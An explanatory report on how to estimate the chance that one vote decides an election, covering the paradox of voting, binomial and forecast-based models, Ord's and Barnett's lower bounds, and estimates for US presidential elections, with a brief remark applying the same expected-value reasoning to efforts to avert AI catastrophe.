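# The chance of casting the decisive vote, and what it implies for efforts to avert AI catastrophe

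## What a decisive vote is

A decisive vote changes who wins an election, or changes each side's chance of winning. Such votes are common in small groups and very rare in large ones. Since the 1950s, economists, political scientists and philosophers have argued over whether this rarity makes voting pointless, or whether the number of people an election affects makes up for it.

Suppose the three members of a committee, a chair, a treasurer and a secretary, must choose between two candidates for a job. If the treasurer and the secretary back the same candidate, the chair's vote changes nothing. If they split, the chair's vote determines the winner. This is true whether the chair votes last or all three vote at the same time. A 2–1 result contains two decisive votes, one from each member of the majority, because removing either would leave a tie. A 3–0 result contains none, because removing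 any one vote would leave the same winner.

If the chair has a million fellow voters instead of two, the chair's candidate could get any number of their votes from 0 to 1,000,000. The chair's vote matters only if that number is exactly 500,000. At 500,001 the candidate wins without the chair's vote, and at 499,999 the candidate is two votes behind and loses even with it. Some of the 1,000,001 possible totals are far more likely than others, so the chance that the chair's vote is decisive is not simply one in 1,000,001.

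### Making a tie and breaking one

The other voters can tie because a million is an even number. If one of them stays at home, the remaining 999,999 cannot tie. The chair's vote can still matter then, by turning a one-vote loss for the candidate into a tie.

| Number of other votes | The one split at which the vote matters | Chance of winning without the vote | Chance of winning with it |
|---|---|---|---|
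| Even (1,000,000) | 500,000 to 500,000 | ½ | 1 |
| Odd (999,999) | 499,999 to 500,000 | 0 | ½ |

The table assumes that a fair coin settles ties. The philosopher Zach Barnett makes the same assumption in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020), and he points out that a decisive vote is therefore worth only half the difference between winning and losing, which people tend to miss. Moving a candidate from one vote behind to one vote ahead takes two votes. The first makes a tie, which raises the chance of winning from 0 to 50%, and the second breaks the tie, which raises it to 100%.

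Some places settle ties by another rule, such as letting a tied motion fail. A supporter's vote then changes nothing if it makes a tie, but passes the motion if it breaks one. The average effect is still one half, because a voter in a large election rarely knows whether the number of other voters will be odd or even. *To vote or not to vote* (Owen and Grofman, 1984) points out that when this number is large and unknown, making a tie and breaking one are almost equally likely.

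In 1981, the election for a municipal court judge in Garfield Heights, Ohio, ended with 11,653 votes for each candidate, and a coin flip settled it. Each of the 23,306 votes was decisive in the sense used here, because without it the voter's candidate would have lost by one vote.

In Garfield Heights, officials found 3,000 ballots that had been missing on election night, then four uncounted cards ten days later, and they had to rule on what voters had meant by eleven wrongly punched cards. Problems like these are a reason to doubt that there is such a thing as the one vote that decided a big election. Jason Brennan's *On the probability of being decisive* (2012) defines a decisive vote as one that breaks a tie, and calls it artificial to speak of a vote's chance of being decisive in a large election. The doubt is fair when applied to the exact tie, but it affects the calculation less than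 it might seem to. Where recounts and courts settle close results, one more vote slightly changes a candidate's chance of winning at many different totals, instead of changing it by a half at one total. If those totals are about equally likely, the small changes add up to roughly the same amount.

### Judging the chance beforehand

Once the votes are in, a given vote either was decisive or was not. Before the count, a voter has only a degree of belief that it will be, like a forecaster's 30% chance of rain. Suppose the chair knows from years of watching the treasurer and the secretary that they agree nine times out of ten. The chair's chance of being decisive is then one in ten. A clerk who overheard the two agreeing at lunch on how to vote should put that chance at zero. The two estimates differ because the chair and the clerk have different information.

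Owen and Grofman define the probability as the citizen's own estimate. Polls and past results can support such an estimate well or poorly, so it need not be arbitrary. It can also be made without any past example of a decisive vote, as Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998) did with election forecasting models in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*. In this report, *d* is the chance, judged before the election, that one given vote is decisive. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, put it at about 1 in 60 million for the average American voter in the 2008 presidential election.

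Economists judge whether a chance like that is worth pursuing by its expected value, which they calculate by multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. A raffle ticket that has a 1 in 200 chance of winning $1,000 and otherwise pays nothing has an expected value of (1/200 × $1,000) + (199/200 × $0) = $5. Such tickets pay $5 on average, so someone who cares only about the money has a reason to buy one at $2 and to refuse one at $10.

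A vote can be treated like the ticket. Let *B*, the stakes, be the total benefit to everyone affected if the better candidate wins, and let *c* be the cost of voting: the time, the bus fare, the wait in line. The comparison is between *d* times *B* and *c*, with the half for ties put in:

½ × *d* × *B* > *c*

When the left side is larger, voting is worth it in expectation. Many authors leave out the factor of one half, sometimes because their figure for the chance already includes it.

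### The paradox of voting

The first people to make this comparison were mostly trying to explain why anyone votes, and they generally counted only the benefit to the voter. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs has each citizen compare the benefits he expects if one party governs with those he expects if the other does. Downs calls the difference the expected party differential, and in his model a citizen who sees no difference abstains.

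In the opening chapter of *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, Downs also counts behaviour in an election as rational only if it serves the purpose of elections, which is to select a government. He gives the example of a man who prefers one party but votes for the other to keep his wife from having a tantrum. Downs concedes that this may be perfectly sensible for the man, but it is irrational within the theory.

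With reasons restricted in this way, it is hard to explain why people vote in large elections. In *Voting as a Rational Choice*, Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) consider an election with a million voters in which each candidate expects between 47 and 53 percent. They put the chance of swinging the result at about 1 in 120,000, which already includes the half for ties. (The other votes can split in about 60,000 ways within that range, so if all the splits are equally likely, the chance of an exact tie is about 1 in 60,000, and half of that is 1 in 120,000.) A voter who would personally be $10,000 better off if one candidate won has an expected gain from voting of about eight cents, and getting to the polling station costs more than that. A rational, self-interested citizen would therefore stay at home, yet millions of people vote, a puzzle known as Downs's paradox of voting.

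One reply is that if every citizen reasoned this way, nobody would vote, and a single voter could then choose the government. Owen and Grofman calculate the turnout at which voting is just worthwhile for a citizen. They treat each vote as an independent coin toss and assume that the inconvenience of voting is a thousandth of what the voter stands to gain from the right result. In an evenly balanced race, that turnout is about 640,000 voters. If each voter instead has a 51% chance of backing the leader, it falls to around 10,000. The coin-toss model is open to serious objections, but other calculations with purely selfish voters, cited by Edlin and colleagues, also predict low turnout, below 1% in a large election. The reply shows that turnout would not fall to zero, but it does not explain why turnout in real elections is so much higher than these calculations predict.

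In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook proposed a different way out. Their formula is

*R* = *PB* − *C* + *D*

where *R* is the voter's reward for voting, *P* is the chance that the vote brings about the preferred result, *B* is the benefit to the voter of that result and *C* is the cost. The new term is *D*, the satisfaction of voting itself, above all of having done one's duty as a citizen. *D* arrives whoever wins, so nothing multiplies it by a tiny probability, and if it is larger than *C* a person will vote even when *P* is zero.

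That probably describes a lot of voters. The explanation is a little too easy, though, because almost any behaviour looks rational once the theorist assumes people have a taste for it. Edlin and colleagues also object that such satisfactions do not explain why turnout varies from one election to another. It is unclear, for instance, why doing one's duty should feel better in a close race. *D* doesn't bear on whether a small chance of deciding the outcome can justify voting, because it is a reason to vote that doesn't depend on affecting the result.

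### The public-spirited voter

The other way out is to change whose benefit goes into *B*. Downs did not equate rationality with selfishness. He notes that people often get great satisfaction from charity, and says that his model "leaves room for altruism". Edlin and colleagues explicitly drop the assumption of selfishness and keep the rest of the calculation. Barnett considers a voter who gives everyone's interests equal weight, including their own. He agrees that a wholly self-interested person would hardly ever have reason to vote. But he is asking whether voting is worthwhile for a public-spirited person, while Downs was asking what explains actual turnout, so Barnett's argument can succeed for such a person even if most voters have other motives.

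Edlin and colleagues' example has the same million voters and the same 1 in 120,000 chance, but the voters live among three million citizens, each of whom would be better off by an average of $10 under the better candidate. The total benefit is $30 million, so the expected value of one vote is $250. That figure depends on the assumed $10 and on the voter being right about which candidate is better. The selfish voter's expected gain was only eight cents, even though that voter stood to gain a thousand times as much as the average citizen does here.

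The chance of being decisive shrinks as the electorate grows. The two calculations differ because a public-spirited voter's stake grows with the number of people who live with the result, while a selfish voter's stake stays the same. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), says that the total value grows in proportion to the number of voters, *n*, while the chance shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. If that is right, the two effects roughly cancel out for a public-spirited voter.

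### The argument in general form

Stripped of its electoral details, the public-spirited voter's reasoning runs as follows.

1. An outcome turns on a total to which many people contribute.
2. Any one contribution has a small chance of tipping the outcome.
3. The outcome matters to very many people, so tipping it the right way would do a great deal of good.
4. The small chance multiplied by the large benefit may therefore exceed the cost of the contribution, and if it does, the contribution is worth making for someone who cares about everyone affected.

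The "may" is needed because a chance can be so small that no realistic number of beneficiaries makes up for it. Brennan thinks this is usually the case in large elections. It is also debatable whether anyone should act on chances of one in many millions, even if the expected benefit is large.

A decisive vote is one kind of pivotal contribution, meaning any single contribution without which a collective outcome would have been different. A donation, a signature or a week's work could also be pivotal. Edlin and colleagues apply their own version of this idea to small gifts to national political campaigns and to answering opinion polls. They suggest that answering a pollster made more sense than voting in the 1950s, because polls were rare, politicians used them in making decisions, and one answer among a thousand had a real chance of moving a published figure from 49% to 50%.

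Some people who work on AI safety, or give money to it, reason the same way about preventing an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably lasting disaster, caused by AI systems. Their contribution might be a donation or a whole career. Instead of deciding a tied election, one person's contribution might prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, which would affect everyone alive at the time and anyone who would have lived afterwards.

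## How a forecast gives the chance of a tie

Edlin and colleagues' million-voter example treats every total between 47% and 53% as equally likely, so the chance of a tie is one divided by the number of totals. Real forecasts have a most likely result and tail off on either side of it, so a tie can be much less likely than some other totals. Counting still works if it is limited to totals close to 50%.

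Suppose a million people will vote in an election, not counting one person who is deciding whether to. A forecast based on polls and past results puts the favourite at 52%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the forecast follows a normal distribution (the usual bell curve), the favourite's share has about a two in three chance of falling within 3 points of 52%, and about a 10.6% chance of falling between 49.5% and 50.5%. That band contains 10,000 possible vote totals. The curve is nearly straight across the band, so a tie, which is in the middle, has about the average chance of those totals, which is 10.6% divided by 10,000, or roughly 1 in 94,000.

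The general formula is

*d* ≈ *f*(½) / *N*

where *N* is the number of other voters and *f*(½) is the height of the forecast distribution at a share of 50%. Neighbouring totals lie 1/*N* apart, so each takes up a slice of the distribution that is 1/*N* wide. In the example *f*(½) is about 10.6. (A height above 1 is no mistake. It is a probability per unit of share, and the whole range from 0 to 100% is one unit.) If the number of other voters is odd, the split that matters is a hair away from 50%, where the height is practically the same.

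*The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) states the formula in terms of the margin between the candidates instead of one candidate's share. A voter who changes sides moves the margin by two votes, so converting between the two versions involves a factor of two.

More uncertainty can raise or lower the chance of a tie. If the standard deviation in the example were 6 points instead of 3, the curve would be lower at 50%, and the chance would fall to about 1 in 160,000. But for a favourite expected to get 60%, the same change raises the chance from about 1 in 19 million to about 1 in 600,000, because a wider curve is higher far from its centre. Doubling the electorate halves the chance if the forecast is no more precise for a large electorate than for a small one. Most of the disagreement about the size of *d* is about whether that condition holds.

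### Treating support as known

The binomial model is the coin-toss model from Owen and Grofman's turnout calculation, with the coin's bias taken as known and fixed. In the example the coin lands on the favourite's side 52% of the time, and a tie requires exactly 500,000 such landings in a million tosses. To get the probability, multiply the number of ways to pick which 500,000 people back the favourite by the chance of any one such pattern. Owen and Grofman simplify the result with Stirling's formula, a standard approximation for large factorials. If *q* is the distance between the coin's bias and one half, it comes to about

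*d* ≈ √(2/π*N*) × exp(−2*Nq*²)

The square root is the chance of a tie with a fair coin. The exponential reduces that chance if the coin is biased. Even a small bias reduces it sharply in a large election, because *N* multiplies the square of the bias in the exponent. With a million voters and a bias of 0.02, the exponent is −800 and the chance of a tie is about 10⁻³⁵¹. The density formula gave 1 in 94,000 for the same election.

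| Favourite's expected share | Forecast with a 3-point standard deviation | Binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 75,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 50.5% | 1 in 76,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 52% | 1 in 94,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁵¹ |
| 55% | 1 in 300,000 | 3 × 10⁻²¹⁸⁶ |

(All rows assume a million other voters.)

The gap arises because the share of heads in a million coin tosses hardly ever strays far from its average. Under the binomial model, the favourite's share has a standard deviation of 0.05 points, a sixtieth of the forecast's 3 points, so a tie is 40 standard deviations from the expected result. Forecasters would be right to dismiss a tie if they knew that each voter had a 52% chance of backing the favourite, independently of the others. But they have only an estimate of 52%, and true support could easily be 49% or 55%.

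The fix is to average the binomial answer over all possible levels of true support, weighting each by its probability. Mulligan and Hunter (2001) do this in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*. Levels of support far from one half contribute almost nothing, and the average reduces to *f*(½)/(*N* + 1), which is the density formula again. In the example, the calculation works as if there were a 1 in 75 chance that true support lies within about 0.06 points of 50%, and a 1 in 1,250 chance of a tie if it does. Multiplying these gives 1 in 94,000.

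*Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote under the Majority Rule* (Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui, 2016) shows that if every level of support from 0 to 100% is equally likely, a voter's chance of casting the decisive vote is exactly one divided by the number of voters, including that voter. The idea goes back at least to papers by Good and Mayer (1975) and Chamberlain and Rothschild (1981).

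The two methods differ less in small votes. For a motion on which about 1,362 votes were cast, the website Understanding Uncertainty calculates a 1 in 46 chance of a tie by fixing support at exactly 50%, and about 1 in 130 by estimating support from the evidence.

### One model, two famous answers

With a fair coin the bias is zero, so the penalty disappears and the chance of a tie is about 0.8/√*N*. Lionel Penrose found this square-root law in 1946, and John Banzhaf popularized it in 1965 through his work on weighted voting. It makes ties look surprisingly common. Barnett's example gives a chance of 1 in 1,250 with 500,000 fellow voters, but the formula gives about 1 in 890 for that many voters and 1 in 1,250 for a million.

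Brennan used the same model in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011) and reached the opposite conclusion. He assumed that each of the 122,293,322 voters in the 2004 US presidential election had a 50.5% chance of backing the better candidate, which makes a vote's chance of being decisive less than 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹. If each voter were exactly 50% likely to back that candidate, a vote's chance of being decisive would be about 1 in 14,000. A difference of half a percentage point, which no pollster can measure, therefore changes the answer by more than 2,600 orders of magnitude.

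*Casting the Decisive Vote* (Ord, 2023) explains both results by where Banzhaf and Brennan put the peak. In an electorate of that size, the model produces an extremely tall, thin spike, which Banzhaf puts exactly on 50% and Brennan puts just beside it. Ord argues that Brennan begs the question, because he assumes that the election is close but not tied and then finds that a tie is very unlikely. If the spike is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%, the dramatic results disappear and the density formula gives 5/*N*.

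Brennan defends his approach in *On the probability of being decisive*. His formula comes from Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky's *Democracy and Decision* (1993), and its inputs are the expected number of voters and the leader's anticipated majority. Gelman had dismissed numbers like 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰ as innumerate. Brennan reasonably objects that a model isn't bad merely because it gives voters in a large election practically no chance of deciding it. He also complains that he had not seen Gelman explain where the standard models go wrong, but Gelman had done so ten years earlier, with Katz and Tuerlinckx. They wrote that letting the coin's bias differ from one half corrects the average result but still leaves a spread that is far too small for a large election.

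Gelman and colleagues also checked the spread against election results. If votes were tosses of a fair coin, the winning margin would shrink in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of voters, and with a million voters it would typically be about a tenth of a percentage point. They took the margin in every state in the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 and fitted a curve proportional to *N* raised to some power. Coin tosses would give a power of −0.5, but the best fit was −0.16, with a standard error of 0.03, which means that elections were only slightly closer in larger states than in small ones.

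Barnett's test is simpler still, because it needs no data on margins. He asks how often the underdog should win if the binomial model is right. With 500,000 voters and a favourite at 50.5%, the underdog's chance of winning or tying is less than one in a trillion. In Brennan's example it is below 8.84 × 10⁻²⁶⁵³, which Barnett compares to a one-in-a-million event happening 442 times in a row. Candidates who lead by a point in the polls sometimes lose, so a model that implies they almost never do can't be a sensible guide to ties either.

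Ord adds the case of the 1985 election in Victoria, Australia, which had 2,461,708 voters. Control of the state's upper house came down to one province, Nunawading, where one more vote for either side would have settled it. Under the model, a tie there is unsurprising only if support was almost exactly even. Nobody knew beforehand whether it was, and the model leaves out that uncertainty.

The assumption that people vote independently is only partly to blame, though it is obviously false for families, unions and regions. Le Breton and colleagues consider an electorate made up entirely of couples, in which each couple's votes are correlated but different couples vote independently. The chance of being decisive falls only slightly, from about 0.80/√*N* to about 0.69/√*N*, and it stays on the order of 1/√*N* as long as the groups remain small. When there is a fixed number of groups that grow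 with the population, such as regions, the chance drops to the order of 1/*N*. This happens because uncertainty about how a whole region will vote doesn't average out in a large electorate the way the quirks of individual households do.

The paper *Altruism and Voting* shows the same contrast in a model where people choose whether to vote. The chance of being decisive is proportional to 1/*N* if the candidates' true support is unknown. If it is known, the chance falls exponentially with *N*, except in special cases where the known support implies a tie.

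### A floor that needs only the underdog's chances

The density formula depends on the height of the forecast curve at one point, and someone who doubts that forecasters know the curve's shape may not want to rely on that height. Ord gives a lower bound on *d* that uses two numbers, *N* and the underdog probability *u*. Its one substantive assumption is that the distribution is unimodal, meaning that it has a single peak, which may be anywhere, including at one end. For simplicity, let *N* be even.

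1. Line up the favourite's possible totals from 0 to *N*. The tie is in the middle, with *N*/2 totals on either side of it.
2. Because there is only one peak, at least one side doesn't contain it. On that side, totals never become less likely as they get closer to the middle, and the tie is at least as likely as any of them.
3. One side consists of all the ways the underdog can win and the other of all the ways the favourite can. The side without the peak therefore has a total probability of at least *u*.
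4. Spread over *N*/2 totals, a probability of at least *u* makes an average of at least 2*u*/*N* each. The tie is at least as likely as every one of these totals, so it is at least as likely as their average.

Hence

*d* ≥ 2*u*/*N*

In an even race, this floor is the one-in-*N* baseline, 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of other voters. If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, the floor is 1/(5*N*), and if the chance is 1%, it is 1/(50*N*). In the running example, the favourite falls short of 50% about a quarter of the time, so the floor is roughly 1 in 2 million.

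That is about 20 times lower than the 1 in 94,000 from the density formula, because the proof covers the worst case, in which the underdog's 25% chance of winning is spread evenly over every losing total for the favourite. A result of 3% for the favourite is then as likely as one of 49%. Nobody believes this about a real election, so the figure is a safe lower bound but a poor estimate.

The same argument covers votes that need a fraction *m* of the total, where *m* is more than a simple majority. In the worst case, the rising side is also the longer one. That side has *mN* totals, so the bound becomes *u*/(*mN*), or 1.5*u*/*N* for a two-thirds majority.

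It doesn't much matter what kind of probability is used, as long as both probabilities are of the same kind. If the best forecasting models give the underdog a 10% chance of winning, they must also give a vote at least a 1/(5*N*) chance of being decisive. A person whose own degree of belief in an upset is 10% is committed to the same minimum for their own vote. Anyone with a single-peaked forecast who believes that a vote in a competitive election has no real chance of mattering would also have to believe that the underdog has no real chance of winning.

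The bound is weak for lopsided races. In the discussion below *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, Gelman points out that 15 to 20 million people vote in California in a presidential election, and that the chance of a tie there is far below 1 in 20 million. This is consistent with Ord's bound. If the underdog in California has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning, the lower bound with 20 million voters is 1 in 100 billion. Another participant in the discussion imagines an intelligence analyst who discovers on the eve of an election that foreign agents control the count, and so puts the chance of being decisive at zero. The analyst is right, but the example doesn't contradict the bound, because the proof assumes that the votes determine the winner.

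Many countries elect representatives by constituency, and the representatives then choose a government. Ord handles this by applying the bound twice and multiplying. Suppose the million voters live in 100 constituencies of 10,000, and the underdog has a 25% chance both in the voter's own constituency and in the contest for a majority of constituencies. The voter has at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of deciding the local seat, and the seat has at least a 1 in 200 chance of deciding the national result, so the vote has at least a 1 in 4 million chance of deciding who governs. In general,

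*d* ≥ 4*u*₁*u*₂ / (*n*₁*n*₂)

where *u*₁ and *n*₁ are the local underdog's chance and the number of local voters, and *u*₂ and *n*₂ are the national underdog's chance and the number of constituencies. The figure for *u*₂ should be the national underdog's chance given that the voter's own constituency is tied, since a tie there may be a sign of how the rest of the country is voting.

The result is half the single-election floor of 1 in 2 million. Ord suspects that the halving comes from assuming the worst case twice, and that two-stage elections may not give voters less influence. The formula also requires constituencies to have equal weight, so in a US presidential election it works only for the chance of deciding one's own state. The Electoral College needs a separate model.

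### Barnett's stronger floor

Barnett independently developed an argument very similar to Ord's. He wants to show that *d* is often at least 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of citizens, because voting is then worthwhile if the stakes also meet a certain condition. Ord's bound reaches 1/*N* only when the race is even. Barnett reaches 1/*N* in less competitive races by adding an assumption about how upsets happen.

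He calls his two assumptions partial unimodality and narrow upsets. Partial unimodality means that the leading candidate is at least as likely to get exactly half the vote as any particular smaller share. It doesn't restrict the shape of the curve above 50%. Narrow upsets means that if the leader fails to win a majority, there is at least a 50% chance that they finish within ten points of their opponent, which in a two-way race means getting between 45% and 50% of the vote.

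Let *u* be the chance that the leader fails to win a majority. At least half of that probability lies in the band between 45% and 50%, which contains *N*/20 totals. The tie is at least as likely as any of these, so its probability is at least *u*/2 divided by *N*/20:

*d* ≥ 10*u*/*N*

The floor is therefore 1/*N* when the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, and 5/*N* when the race is even. In the running example it is about 1 in 400,000, well below the 1 in 94,000 from the density formula.

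The assumption that upsets are narrow looks safe. Barnett examined the US Senate races from 2010 to 2018 and found twelve in which the leader in the polling average lost. In eleven, the leader lost by ten points or less, and the exception was Kansas in 2014. In the running example, about 96% of upsets are that narrow.

Barnett defends partial unimodality with an argument about evidence. If an honest poll finds 53% support for a candidate, that result is least surprising if her true support is 53%, slightly more surprising if it is 52% or 54%, and very surprising if it is 30% or 80%. A voter who learns from such polls should therefore end up with a probability distribution that has a single peak around 53%. He mentions an exception in a footnote. If one poll puts the candidate at 55% and another at 45%, and the voter knows that one of them is fraudulent but not which, then 50% is less likely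 than either 45% or 55%.

### Forecasts with two peaks

Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, accept Barnett's derivation and his assumption about upsets, but object that exceptions like the fraudulent poll are less contrived than he suggests. In each of their examples, a candidate is projected to get 52%, as in the election above, but something could make 48% more likely than 50%.

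In one example, some part of the population is hard to poll. The result will be close to 52% if the pollsters have solved this problem and close to 48% if they haven't. In another, a terrorist attack just before the election might move 4% of voters from the more dovish candidate to her opponent. In a third, a guru's followers make up 4% of the electorate and vote as he instructs. He currently supports the leading candidate but could change his mind. In each example, a result near 50% is unlikely whichever way things turn out.

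Their evidence that such things happen is reasonably good. Polls before the 2016 US presidential election underrepresented white voters without college degrees, and some voters swung to Trump late. Studies of other elections find that people who decide late are easily moved by campaign events, and that a traditional chief's endorsement can sway votes. This evidence shows that opinion can shift in blocs, but not that forecasts have a dip at 50%, which would require the possible shifts to be of roughly one known size.

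Liron and Enoch have two pieces of evidence for an actual dip, and neither is strong. One is Nate Silver's September 2014 forecast for the US Senate, in which Republicans were most likely to finish with 52 seats but more likely to have 49 or 50 than 51. That forecast is about seats, though, and partial unimodality is about a candidate's share of the vote in one election. The other is Mulligan and Hunter's study. In their data on state legislatures, margins of 0 to 4 votes are noticeably rarer than margins of 20 to 24 votes. But thousands of people vote in these elections, so a dip a few votes wide is much narrower than a valley between 48% and 52%. Mulligan and Hunter connect the dip to recounts, which officials hold when a result is very close and which can change the recorded margin. On a larger scale, they find that state legislative races decided by less than ten points are spread about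 evenly over that range. This doesn't rule out two-peaked forecasts in particular elections, because the peaks would fall in different places and blur together when thousands of elections are combined.

Liron and Enoch report that Barnett, in correspondence with them, suggested that such effects are probably rare and small and tend to cancel out. He also pointed out that a second peak can fall on 50%, making a tie more likely, if the possible error is about as large as the leader's advantage. Liron and Enoch answer with a case in which the second peak can't fall on 50%. In their example, a candidate represents a minority that usually has low turnout but whose members would turn out if polls showed a close race. The shift then occurs only when the race is close, so it always carries the result past 50%.

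Barnett also replies that voters rarely know about a second peak, and a peak they don't know about can't affect what it makes sense for them to do. Liron and Enoch tentatively suggest that uncertainty about the shape of the forecast is a different kind of uncertainty, which perhaps shouldn't go into the same calculation. It is hard to see why not, since a voter who is unsure which of several distributions is right can average them, weighted by plausibility, and the average is itself a distribution with a definite height at 50%. Their better point is that a voter sometimes knows something specific about an election, and then can't rely on what is true of elections in general.

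Ord had considered the problem before their paper appeared. His proof needs only one side of the distribution to be free of peaks, so it still holds with any number of peaks on the other side. If there is a peak on each side, the bound can still apply to each scenario separately. Suppose a voter expects a landslide but has no idea for whom. One single-peaked forecast may give one candidate a 95% chance, and a similar forecast may give the other candidate a 95% chance. The underdog has a 5% chance in both, so the vote has at least a 1/(10*N*) chance of being decisive whichever forecast is right. This answers the problem, but the bound may be weaker because the voter has to use the underdog's chance within each scenario, which can be far smaller than either candidate's overall chance.

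How much smaller depends on how sharp the peaks are. In the running example, suppose there is a 75% chance that the polls are sound and the favourite's expected share is 52%, and a 25% chance that they are badly off and it is 48%. If the result varies around the expected share with a standard deviation of one point in each scenario, the forecast has two clear peaks and violates partial unimodality. Both bounds still hold, because the density formula gives a chance of a tie of about 1 in 185,000, which is above Ord's floor of about 1 in 2 million and Barnett's of about 1 in 400,000. Barnett's bound fails only when the standard deviation within each scenario drops below about 0.8 points, and Ord's when it drops below about 0.65. At half a point, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 37 million, far below both floors.

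Forecasts are rarely that precise. A single poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points from random sampling alone. Averaging many polls reduces this error, but leaves uncertainty about turnout and about who refuses to answer. The size of a possible shift is also usually unknown in advance. A terrorist attack might move 1% of voters or 6%, and each additional possibility fills in some of the valley. The guru is the most difficult case for Ord and Barnett because his followers are a bloc of known size that moves together.

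The two-peak objection shows that neither lower bound is guaranteed, and that Barnett's, which requires more, fails sooner. It doesn't support a figure close to Brennan's. For a voter with no special information about a competitive two-candidate race, both lower bounds are reasonable, and the true chance is probably several times higher. A voter who knows about the guru should include the guru in the forecast and see how high it is at 50%, instead of using either bound.

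## Estimates for real elections

The density formula gives the chance of a tie in a single contest, but a US presidential election consists of 51. The states and the District of Columbia have 538 electoral votes between them, and almost every state gives all of its votes to the candidate who wins there. A candidate needs 270 to become president. A state is critical if neither candidate can reach 270 without it. One person's vote decides the election only if their state is both tied and critical.

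### The 2008 calculation

Gelman and colleagues estimated a voter's chance of casting the decisive vote in each state in the 2008 race between Barack Obama and John McCain. Their calculation has four steps.

1. Simulate the election 10,000 times from a forecast, in this case Nate Silver's of 24 October 2008. Each simulation gives Obama's margin in every state. Multiplying a percentage margin by the state's expected turnout turns it into a number of votes.
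2. For a state with *E* electoral votes, find the share of simulations in which it is critical, meaning that the candidates are fewer than *E* electoral votes apart in the rest of the country. A gap of exactly *E* counts as half, because the trailing candidate could then only tie the Electoral College by winning the state.
3. Take the simulations in which the gap is *E* or less and find the average and standard deviation of the state's own margin in them. Fit a smooth curve with that centre and spread. Its height at a margin of zero is the chance of a tie.
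4. Multiply the chance that the state is critical by the chance that it is tied if critical.

The smooth curve is needed because 10,000 simulations would almost never include an exact tie. Step 3 leaves out the other simulations because results in different states move together. Obama was ahead in October 2008, so New Mexico was likely to be critical only if McCain did better than his polls nationwide, in which case he would probably have done better than them in New Mexico too. The state's margin in those simulations can therefore differ considerably from its margin in the forecast as a whole.

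New Mexico had a 1.2% chance of being critical. If it was, 1,000 extra voters for one side had a 1.3% chance of flipping it, so a single voter had a chance of about 1 in 77,000. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 1 in 6 million that one vote there would decide the election. Gelman and colleagues estimated that votes were most likely to be decisive in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where the chance was about 1 in 10 million. The average over all states, weighted by turnout, was 1 in 60 million. In New York, California and Texas the chance was closer to 1 in a billion.

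Large states are more likely to be critical but less likely to be tied. California, with 55 electoral votes, had an 18% chance of being critical and, if it was, a 1 in 100 million chance of a tie. New Hampshire had less than a 1% chance of being critical and, if it was, a 1 in 70,000 chance of a tie.

These figures already include the factor of one half for ties. The curve in step 3 gives the chance of a single margin, such as an exact tie, but a vote can matter at two margins, by breaking a tie or by making one. Each is worth half a win, so the height of the curve at zero is the full gain in the candidate's chance of winning the state. The 1 in 60 million figure therefore needs no extra factor of one half in the comparison of costs and benefits.

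### Why the curve has fat tails

The curve in step 3 is a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. It looks much like a normal curve near its centre but falls off far more slowly in the tails. At five standard deviations from the centre of a normal curve, a t curve with the same scale is about 1,800 times as high. Fewer degrees of freedom make the tails fatter, and statisticians often choose 4 when they want results that don't depend on the data being perfectly normal. Gelman and colleagues chose it to allow for shocks that the forecast didn't anticipate.

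In a close state, the choice between a normal curve and a t curve hardly matters. An Ohio voter's chance of casting the decisive vote is 1 in 29 million with the normal curve and 1 in 32 million with the t curve. But in Utah, a safe Republican state, the t curve raises a voter's chance from about 1 in a quadrillion to 1 in 5 billion. In the District of Columbia, which is overwhelmingly Democratic, it raises the chance from 5 × 10⁻⁸⁵ to 2 × 10⁻¹².

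The estimate for the District of Columbia therefore changes by more than 70 orders of magnitude depending on an assumption that no set of past elections could test, so the 2 × 10⁻¹² is not a measurement. In a 2016 discussion of later estimates, Gelman similarly calls figures around one in a billion speculative and dependent on the model, but figures around one in a million "pretty solid". He says the latter can also be derived by counting the realistic outcomes in a state.

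New Hampshire is easy to check in this way. About 700,000 people vote there in a presidential election. If all results within five percentage points either way are equally likely, there are about 70,000 possible margins, each with a chance of 1 in 70,000. This calculation needs no simulation or choice of tail, and it gives the same answer as the 2008 estimate.

### Other years, and answers ten times apart

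In their 1998 paper, Gelman and colleagues did the same multiplication in the opposite order for the 1992 election. They estimated the chance that a state would be tied, then refitted their forecast assuming that tie and used it to estimate the chance that the state would be critical. Their forecast used economic figures, past votes and polls from two months before the election. They estimated the chance of casting the decisive vote at about 1 in 10 million for most states, with 1 in 3.5 million in Vermont and lower chances in states such as Utah and Nebraska.

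They also ran the model for nine earlier elections, from 1952 to 1988, leaving out 1968 because a third-party candidate won several states. The chance was again near 1 in 10 million in six of the nine. In the landslides of 1964, 1972 and 1984, it was on the order of 1 in hundreds of millions everywhere. The highest values, about 1 in 1.5 million, were for small states in close years, such as Nevada in 1960 and Alaska in 1976.

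In 2016 Pierre-Antoine Kremp, who had built an open-source election forecast, applied the 2008 method to the race between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump.

| State and year | Chance that the state is critical | Chance of a tie if it is | Chance of deciding the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire, 2008 | under 1% | 1 in 70,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| New Hampshire, 2016 | 4% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1 million |
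| Pennsylvania, 2016 | 17% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 2 million |
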